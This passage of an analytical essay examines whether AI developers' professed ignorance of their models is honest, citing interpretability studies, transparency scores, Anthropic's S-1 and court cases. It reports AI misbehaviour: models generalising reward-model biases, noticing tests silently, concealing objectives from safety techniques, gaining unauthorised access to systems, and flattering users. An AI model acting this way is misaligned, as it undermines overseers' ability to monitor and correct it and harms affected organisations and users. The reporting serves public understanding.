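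Defenders of the blunt version reply that it corrects a mistake. Many people feel safe with AI partly because they think of it as ordinary software, which somebody wrote and could explain. Learning that it is as hard to predict as the weather, or as hard to read as a brain, would not reassure them. The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. They disagree about whether to judge the statement by its own accuracy or by whether it gives listeners a more accurate picture than they had before.

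Amodei states the admission in both qualified and blunt forms. In one sentence he limits it to what nobody knows "at a specific or precise level", but elsewhere he writes that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" and calls this essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He concedes in a footnote that people understand many things in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes. "Unprecedented" is also hard to reconcile with the long history of anaesthetics, which doctors used without fully understanding how they work. Journalists will usually quote the blunt sentence and leave out the footnote.

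The objectors have the better case, at least for statements by developers. Anyone can rebut the claim that developers have "no idea" how their models work by pointing to Anthropic's account of how Claude adds two numbers, and a listener who notices the exaggeration may dismiss the rest of the warning. The phrase also helps a company that wants to say it could not have foreseen a harm. Developers could instead say "We can't reliably predict what it will do in a new situation", which is true and nearly as short.

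## How much is unknown, and how much is withheld

When a developer says it can't reliably predict what its model will do, listeners may not know why. Perhaps nobody could answer the question yet on any budget. Perhaps the developer could find the answer but hasn't run the test. Or the developer may know the answer and withhold it. Outsiders don't have the answer in any of these cases, so they can easily mistake one for another.

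In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for the uncertainty about AI's risks: training produces systems without a blueprint, the analysis of AI risk has large gaps, and outside researchers often cannot examine the weights of a company's models. They do not say how much each contributes, but other evidence allows a rough judgement.

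### What nobody can yet explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps behind particular answers by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic was then selling. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model, with 30 million features in place of the neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many match something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features activated which others, cut the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. Where the imitation differed from the real model, they added an error term that nobody can interpret.

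One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude completed with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to make "Austin" more likely. This suggested that Claude had not simply memorised a similar sentence. But the graph described only the imitation, so the researchers then tested Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, Claude named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". Claude was therefore using Texas as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so it was using a shortcut as well.

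The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They also could not explain how Claude selects which earlier words to draw on, because they copied that part of the model without analysing it. Anthropic added that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of only tens of words, while newer models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

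Another experiment in the study is relevant to Salvaggio's view that we know why models write what they do because "it's the data". Anthropic's researchers first trained a model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, these programs gave higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, for example. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of the biases, and it began to act on others as well. When asked for a poem, it often added a second poem about the task.

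The researchers had designed this data and knew what was in it, but they had to look inside the model to find a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations. Suppressing this and related features cut the chance of the extra poem from about 48% to 12%. But when the model recommended chocolate as the best ingredient for soup, it did so mostly because of a separate habit tied to recipes. The researchers could not have learned from the training data alone which behaviour came from a narrow habit and which from a general tendency to please the scorer. The difference matters because a general tendency can carry over to situations that the training never covered.

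Explanations of this kind can be wrong. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found activity that seemed to predict the emotional situations in the pictures. Their standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for the number, so some looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks that have learned nothing because their weights are still random. The Dallas experiment is more convincing than most because the researchers predicted how Claude's answer would change and then changed it to "Sacramento", which a network with random weights would not have produced.

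A newer method translates a model's internal activity into text without tracing each step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works with two copies of a model. One copy learns to turn an activation, the list of numbers at one point inside the model, into an English description. The other learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt numbers as close as possible to the originals. If the match is close, the description must carry much of the information in the original activation.

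But this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that misleads a human reader, so the researchers checked their findings by other means. When they used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test but its output did not mention this.

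In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey, first author of the 2025 tracing study, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. Its main aim had been to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. That has proven difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already uses such translation tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

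One of Lindsey's reasons for the change is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. So one of the easier ways to monitor models is getting worse while researchers are getting better at examining their internals. It is therefore not obvious that developers understand their newest models better than they understood the models of 2024.

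Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most of the neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Many researchers came to believe that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata mostly attributes this belief to flaws in early models and weak tools. Ordinary improvements to one early model's design made 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret.

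Goodfire has a commercial interest in this good news, but a study from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also found that neurons could help an auditor uncover hidden behaviour. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than programs trained for the purpose. Even if Cammarata is right, someone who knows what each neuron responds to still has to work out how a great many of them combine to produce an answer.

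All this is strong evidence that developers are not pretending when they say they don't understand how their models work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both tried to reverse-engineer models and have turned to more limited goals.

### What companies know and do not publish

The public cannot find out how much text some models were trained on because companies withhold the figure, not because models are hard to interpret. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power used in training and how the company had put together the training data. OpenAI had published much of this for GPT-3 three years earlier. It gave competition and safety as its reasons for the change, and did not claim that the details were unknown.

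Such secrecy is now common. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no items. The items cover what went into a company's main model (34), the model itself (30) and how people use it (36). A company gets a point for each item it has disclosed enough about. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, then gave the companies a chance to respond.

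The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The table shows the share of points that companies earned on the subjects they disclosed least and, for comparison, on their rules for users.

| Subject | Example of what the index looks for | Average | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of training data | Amount of data and mix of languages | 15% | 0% | 0% |
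| Usage | How much people use the model, and for what | 25% | 60% | 20% |
| Computing power | Computing power and energy used in training | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Impact | Which businesses and governments use the model | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Acquisition of data | Main sources of licensed and crawled data | 31% | 25% | 8% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests, published at release | 32% | 60% | 60% |
| Rules for users | What people may and may not do with the model | 69% | 100% | 60% |

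Ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the low scores. A company that trains a model knows roughly how much text it collected and how much computing power it paid for. If a supplier holds a figure the company lacks, Wan and colleagues generally give the company the point for saying so and naming the supplier. A company that rented its computers and did not know how much energy they used could therefore have scored by saying so, but ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact.

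The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell by 17 points in 2025, losing most of that gain. The fall is not a clean measure of growing secrecy, because both the index and the way companies' reports were prepared had changed. Of the 100 items in the 2025 index, 55 were new, only nine were unchanged, and some of the rest were stricter. In 2024 every company had prepared its own report, often publishing information for the first time. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers had to compile the other six from public sources.

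Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Declining to fill in the form is also a way of disclosing less. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia all declined to take part and the researchers did not score them, so the average leaves out the least willing companies.

Companies have reasons for secrecy besides embarrassment. Wan and colleagues say that describing training data risks copyright lawsuits, and that a company may gain an advantage by hiding how it uses its computers. They add that reporting risks could also invite lawsuits, whereas good results on tests of ability help sell the product. IBM, whose business customers ask where the data came from, disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million. Its score is evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. But Granite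 is a small model, and a company developing the most advanced models has more to lose by helping its rivals.

The index partly supports the critics who say that developers use talk of mystery to cover their own choices. It is good evidence that companies choose to withhold a great deal, but it does not show that they usually explain this by saying their models are black boxes. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI told readers that it was withholding the details, rather than presenting them as a mystery.

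A company can know a lot about a system without explaining its inner workings, as a dispute over health insurance shows. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's refusal rate for such care more than doubled after the tool went live. According to a lawsuit, patients who appealed won about nine times in ten, but fewer than one in 500 appealed.

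The patients who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so we cannot conclude that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong. But the figures were alarming enough to justify an investigation, and the company could have produced them by counting its own decisions. As Cofone puts it, "'It's too complex' isn't an answer to a question about outcome distributions." In March 2026 a federal court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal documents, including policies, training materials and details of how its AI review board works.

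### What companies could find out

Other facts are missing because nobody has looked for them. Touzet and colleagues observe that most published estimates of AI risk measure what a model can do, which is only one part of the risk. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers also work out how a fault could lead to a disaster, and estimate how likely and how harmful each outcome would be. AI developers could use these methods, although their estimates would be rough because they have little history to work from. Some developers may already have done more of this analysis than they have published.

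A clearer case is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot began to flatter people extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that, despite testing before release, the problem became apparent only through users' reports, and that OpenAI had little insight into what its training was changing inside the model.

That can't be the whole explanation. In its account of the episode, published that May, OpenAI said that the tests it used to decide on a release had not included one for sycophancy, and that some of its expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. Such tests already existed, and Ren and colleagues had included one in their 2024 comparison. OpenAI could have shown its chatbot a terrible business plan and checked whether it praised the plan, without understanding how the model worked internally.

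OpenAI had not run a sycophancy test before release, so it had no result to hide, but its ignorance was not inevitable. The case therefore fits neither side of Alondra Nelson's contrast between strategic opacity and technical inevitability. In Nelson's other terms, the uncertainty was epistemic, because more research would have reduced it. But the uncertainty about how Claude's weights work is also epistemic, so the term does not distinguish a missing test from an unsolved scientific problem, though the two are very different. Robert Proctor's account of agnotology fits the case better, because it also covers ignorance that arises when people choose to study one thing and neglect another.

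No company can run every test, since people can ask a chatbot anything. It seems fair to blame a developer for not testing for a fault if others had already described it, a test existed, and running the test would have taken little effort compared with releasing the model. The ChatGPT update meets all three conditions. A fault that nobody had imagined would meet none of them. The laboratory trials that Anthropic supported to learn whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon are an intermediate case, because the danger was well known but the test was slow and its results were ambiguous.

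Sometimes an outsider cannot tell whether a company has checked that its test scores are reliable. If the questions in a test were also in a model's training data, the model may be reproducing answers it has seen, and its score will overstate what it can do. None of the 13 companies in the index adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. A company gets a point only if it both measures the overlap and publishes it, so a zero could mean either that it never checked or that it checked and withheld the result. A journalist could ask which it was, and the company could answer without revealing any of its data.

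A company can also have the facts in its records without anybody knowing them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, outside investigators had so much evidence that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable", according to Axios.

Secrecy can also make an unsolved question harder to solve, and here Nelson's accusation has more force. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work on neurons but regrets that "we have no idea" whether its techniques apply to companies' models with unpublished architectures. In such cases a commercial decision keeps out people who might have found an explanation, so some of what looks like a technical limit is a result of secrecy. Secrecy probably doesn't explain most of it, since the companies' own researchers have full access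 and still cannot explain their models. It would be unwise for a developer to publish the weights of a model that can break into other people's computers, but it could let more outside researchers study the model under a confidentiality agreement, as Cofone says auditors already do when reviewing code.

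## Whether professed ignorance helps a company sell, raise money or avoid rules

A developer may gain by saying it does not understand its model, even if it withholds nothing. Critics think the mystery attracts customers and investors, while supporters think the admission drives customers away, so no company would invent it. Both sides are guessing how people respond, and researchers have measured some relevant responses.

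### Customers who find AI magical

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, ran seven studies and found that people who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 senior executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

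The studies mostly found the opposite. One compared 27 countries, using an index of AI skills and a survey that asked, for example, whether AI products made people's lives easier. The share of people who gave favourable answers was, on average, about six percentage points lower in a country with twice the skills score of another. The difference shrank to just under four points when the researchers adjusted for life expectancy, education and income.

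In the other six studies, people took a multiple-choice test about AI. A negative number in the table means that those who scored higher were less willing to use AI. The tests and scales varied, so the sizes of the numbers can't be compared between rows.

| Participants | What the study measured | Coefficient for knowledge of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use AI for written assignments | −0.05 |
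| 401 people online | Reported use of AI over six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people, representative of the US | Preference for AI over a human on five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 people online | Interest in AI products and services | −0.04 |
| 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | −0.05 |
| 1,006 people online, tasks that seem to need human qualities | Preference for AI over a human | −0.12 |
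| The same study, other tasks | Preference for AI over a human | +0.08 |

The undergraduates chose a point on a five-point scale, from not using a chatbot to handing in its work unchanged. A student who got ten more of the 25 questions right would on average have scored a modest half a point or so lower. About 42% of the students failed a check that they were reading the questions, but the result held without them.

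Tully and colleagues explain the pattern partly by people finding AI magical. Someone who does not know how a program can judge whether a joke is funny may feel awe when it does. In the study of 1,006 Americans, people who knew less about AI were more likely to find it magical, and this accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between knowing less and preferring AI. The last two rows of the table fit this explanation. When a task did not seem to need human qualities, there was less to marvel at, and people who knew more about AI were keener on it.

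In the study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more interested in using it, even though they thought it less capable and feared it more. This is the best evidence for the critics' view that mystery helps sell AI, but it does not support their usual explanation, that mystery makes a product seem powerful.

The researchers also measured what people knew and whether AI seemed magical to them, without changing either. People who enjoy writing, for instance, might know more about AI and prefer to write their own poems. So the studies cannot show that a company would sell more by making its product more mysterious. Tully and colleagues still advise marketers to emphasise the magic, but the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that this may lead customers to overestimate what AI can do.

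### Patients who distrust a black box

Longoni also worked on experiments that point the other way. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found that people were reluctant to use medical AI partly because it seemed to them a black box (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, 2021).

People rated their understanding of a doctor's decisions at 5.31 on a seven-point scale, and their understanding of an algorithm's at 4.20. They were also more willing to use the doctor (5.18) than the algorithm (4.61). After a brief explanation of how the decision was made, both differences almost vanished, with willingness at 5.31 for the algorithm and 5.32 for the doctor.

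Both sets of results can be right. A student who lets a chatbot write a love poem risks little and may enjoy the surprise, while a patient has more reason to want an explanation. The studies also differ because Tully and colleagues tested what people knew about AI, whereas Cadario and colleagues changed how well people felt they understood it. A short explanation can give someone that feeling without teaching them much.

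Cadario and colleagues also found that people think they understand doctors' decisions better than they do. This may help explain why Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman both brought up the human mind or brain when interviewers pressed them about black boxes. If some of the distrust of AI comes from people overrating how well they understand each other, reminding them that human minds are also hard to understand could make an opaque machine seem less objectionable.

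These experiments all concern how people perceive AI, but none showed participants a developer's statement that it did not understand its own model. Such a statement might well have a different effect. A patient who cannot follow an algorithm may assume that its developer can, and an admission of ignorance would remove that reassurance. Researchers could easily test this by showing the same product to two randomly chosen groups, including the developer's admission for only one, and asking both what they would use the product for and what they would pay.

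Sales figures are a poor substitute for such a test. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 12 times the figure a year earlier. Amodei repeated his warnings throughout that year, so they did not ruin the business. But customers may have bought Claude because it writes good code, and might have bought just as much of it from a company that gave no such warnings.

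### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that the section has more than four times as many words as the one Meta wrote for its first sale of shares.

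Headlines concentrated on the filing's warning about consequences, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Anthropic says more about the limits of its understanding in other passages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result." Anthropic also warns that models may work too fast for human reviewers to keep up, and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models."

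These statements are narrower than Amodei's "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and more useful to investors, who can ask how Anthropic measures alignment and how many people review its models' work.

Anthropic had been more specific two months earlier, in a risk report it published under its own safety policy. The report discussed an unreleased model called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as being "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models could do. That explanation shows what had gone wrong with the measurements, whereas "may decline" leaves open whether anything has gone wrong yet.

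### Why companies list their own dangers

American companies have to tell investors about the main risks of owning their shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) notes on its cover that the SEC does not guarantee that these disclosures are accurate. The law relies instead on the threat of lawsuits. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one it needed to include. They generally do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them.

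Suppose Anthropic sold shares at $100, and the price fell to $60 after one of its models did something disastrous. If the filing for the share sale had not mentioned this kind of danger, buyers could argue that Anthropic had misled them and try to recover the $40 they lost on each share. That argument would be much harder to make if the filing had described the danger clearly. Disclosing the danger therefore protects Anthropic as well as informing buyers, but it does not help a bystander whom the model hurt.

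A company can therefore lose a lot of money by leaving out a risk but very little by including one that never materialises, so lawyers tend to list many. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida and noted that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The length of Anthropic's section is weak evidence of candour, and the inclusion of a risk reveals little about how likely Anthropic thinks it is.

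A commentary by The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk had done Anthropic little harm and helped its brand, but that a prospectus is different because the company is legally liable for what it states there. This is right about statements of fact, which a company cannot safely invent in a filing. It is less persuasive about warnings of what might happen, since companies mostly face liability for warning too little.

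Vague warnings can also expose a company to legal claims, because saying that something might happen when it already has can mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had discovered a privacy bug in its social network Google+ and then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

That may be why some of Anthropic's admissions are in the past tense. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Rijo reports that when Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, it added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically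 faster progress due to AI. Later that month it told investors that it had met the definition. An executive who says on a podcast that nobody understands these models faces much less pressure to revise the remark as the facts change.

Commentators disagree about whether the warnings were also a sales pitch. Ortutay suggests that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down both the danger and how much Anthropic would give up for safety. He thinks the company wanted to sound as normal as possible.

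The filing's wording supports Mowshowitz on this point. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. In the filing's best-known sentence, Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" by people inside and outside the company. If Anthropic thought fear would help sell shares, it could have used stronger language. Ortutay may still be right that a reputation for taking danger seriously helps the company, since a calm tone also fits that reputation.

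Nobody can measure the effect of these admissions from Anthropic's share price, because investors had heard most of them for years before they could buy shares. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about the risks to the public, and calls for a second kind of prospectus written for them.

### The year investors said the black box was solved

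Professed ignorance could help a company avoid rules if lawmakers decided that they could not regulate what nobody understands. It could also frighten lawmakers into passing rules, as David Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to do. In 2023 some opponents of regulation instead told governments that developers now understood their models.

In 2023 a House of Lords committee in Britain held an inquiry into large language models. In written evidence, the Californian venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that supporters of safety rules often called AI models black boxes, but said that recent advances had resolved the problem. The firm's founders joined other investors, company founders and researchers in repeating the claim in a letter to President Biden that November, a few days after he signed an executive order on AI.

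The claim that researchers had solved the black-box problem supported an argument for open models. Supporters of open-source software say it is safer because anyone can read the code and report faults. An obvious objection is that nobody can read a model's weights in this way. If the claim were true, this objection would fail, and governments would have less reason to treat published models differently from other software.

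But researchers had not solved interpretability. In May 2023 OpenAI described its understanding of how language models work internally as "still very limited". That October, Anthropic researchers published a study that separated the activity of 512 neurons into thousands of features, many of which a person could interpret, but the model had only one layer and was far too small to run a useful chatbot. Altman conceded in Geneva in May 2024 that interpretability was unsolved. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers were satisfied with the results of their tracing method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

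The signatories may have believed what they wrote, since someone outside the field could easily mistake a promising result for a solution. They may also have cared more about open software than money. But the mistake suited Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups and in December 2023 led a large investment in Mistral, a French developer that was publishing the weights of its models.

Amodei later argued from the opposite premise against the same kind of product, calling open source a "red herring". Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps secret, so each side described the science in a way that favoured its own business. That is a reason to check both claims, but it doesn't settle which is true. On the narrow question of whether anyone can interpret the weights, Amodei was right.

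A company may also want to claim knowledge to one audience and ignorance to another. Amodei says that opacity keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, so a developer selling to a bank would want to say that it understands its model. The experiments on medical AI suggest that patients would also like to hear this.

Lawmakers who are suspicious when a company says it does not understand its models should be at least as suspicious when a company says it does. They may require tests that turn out to be unnecessary if they believe a company that exaggerates its ignorance, but believing one that exaggerates its understanding may lead them not to require the tests that would have shown it was wrong.

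## Whether professed ignorance excuses a company in law and in public opinion

The argument that a company cannot be to blame for what it did not understand is philosophically weak, but weak arguments sometimes succeed in court. Companies have already defended themselves before tribunals, courts and regulators by arguing that their systems were limited or acted independently, with mixed results.

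### The airline and its chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt booked, then learned from Air Canada's staff that the airline did not allow this.

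Air Canada's defence has become the standard example of a company blaming its machine. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the tribunal, wrote that "in effect, Air Canada suggests the chatbot is a separate legal entity" and called this "a remarkable submission". But Low (2024) quotes the full passage in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, and it shows that the airline's argument was broader. Air Canada denied liability for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", which would include human staff, and did not explain why. The idea of a separate legal entity was Rivers's attempt to make sense of this argument. The case is therefore weaker evidence than its fame suggests for the claim that companies argue that their AI is independent of them.

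Rivers found that the airline owed its customers a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Rivers did not need to know how the chatbot had produced its answer, because the airline's duty concerned what it told customers on its website.

### A warning that helped OpenAI

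OpenAI did better in a defamation case over a false accusation. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, it produced an invented summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

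Cason gave three independent reasons for ruling in OpenAI's favour, according to *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026). One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the summary as fact. She found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information" (*US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed*, MLex, 2025). Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the summary (*Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Loeb & Loeb, 2025). Cason's other reasons were that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and had no damages to recover.

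A company that warns users that some answers will be false is making a modest admission of ignorance, since it does not know which ones. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that defended OpenAI in this case, credits the victory partly to how "meticulously" the company warns its users.

Such warnings may protect other companies less. Defamation depends on how a reader understands the words, so a warning to the reader matters more than it would if a chatbot had deleted somebody's files. Riehl was also the only reader in question. If he had believed the story and published it, his own readers would not have seen OpenAI's warning. Each of Cason's reasons was enough by itself, so OpenAI would have won even if Riehl had believed the story.

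Her finding on fault may matter more in later cases. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman observes that she rejected the idea that a developer is liable for everything its model makes up simply because the model makes things up. He also reads her as implying that a company which takes steps against false answers cannot have acted with "actual malice" (knowing that a statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was). On this reading, a developer is protected by the steps it took against false answers, and admitting that its model produces them would not be enough.

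### OpenAI's claim that it could not correct a birthday

European data protection law gives people the right to have companies correct false information about them. In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna-based privacy group, complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure.

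According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, arguing that this was not possible. Noyb says the company told it that it could block the date only by blocking all information about Schrems, and that accuracy in language models "remains an area of active research". OpenAI might describe the exchange differently.

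This plea is the closest in these cases to a real admission of ignorance, and it is partly justified, because a language model contains no list of birthdays in which someone could change one entry. But Schrems had also asked what data OpenAI held about him and where it came from, and noyb says the company disclosed nothing. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, pointed out that a company can keep records of its training data, so the difficulty of editing the weights does not excuse poor records.

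De Graaf argued that technology has to follow the law, "not the other way around." The law is a little less strict than this suggests, because it requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to correct inaccurate data, and OpenAI could argue that no reasonable step existed. It would then have to explain why it chose to have its chatbot answer questions about people's birthdays at all. A chatbot that declined these questions would have been less useful, but it would not have got Schrems's birthday wrong.

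In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint over the case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered, falsely, that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the answer also included true details, such as his home town and the number of his children. OpenAI later updated its model to correct the story, but noyb still argued that the company had broken the law. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision, so it is still unclear whether "we cannot correct it" is a defence in Europe.

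### California bars one excuse

California has banned a defence other than ignorance. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in civil cases that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Maggy Krell, the assemblywoman who wrote the law, cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, and said the law would help ensure accountability (Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025)).

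California Civil Code section 1714.46 bars defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI acted on its own. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and the section still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. Suppose an AI agent, told to tidy a customer's computer, wipes it instead. Its developer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but it may still argue that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do this.

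AB 316 therefore stops a company from blaming its AI, but not from pleading ignorance. The customer still has to show that the company was careless, or that some other rule makes it liable. Judges might have rejected the forbidden defence anyway, as Rivers did in Canada, but the ban saves victims the expense of arguing about it and stops a company's lawyer from blaming the AI in front of a jury.

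### Europe's rules for defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies a stricter rule to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

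The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used professionally. It does not cover a damaged reputation or the price of an air ticket, so neither Walters nor Moffatt could have used it. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, although an old product can count as new if it is substantially modified.

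Two provisions deal with products that are hard to explain. First, if a claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity, she need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company may try to prove otherwise. A recital, which is an explanatory paragraph before the legal rules, gives the example of a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining "the inner workings of an AI system". She does not have to explain why the system is hard to understand either (Council of the EU, 2024).

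The Directive also contains a defence that seems to suit AI developers, which lawyers call the development risk defence. A company escapes liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew, so a developer gains nothing by failing to read published research. National governments may remove the defence for certain types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

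### One claim, step by step

Suppose a company launches a health chatbot in Portugal in March 2027. In June a woman in Lisbon asks it how much of a liquid painkiller she can safely take. It confuses milligrams with millilitres and tells her to take ten times the right dose. She spends a week in hospital, which costs her €4,000 in lost wages and medical bills. The company says it is sorry, but nobody, including its own engineers, can explain why the model made this mistake.

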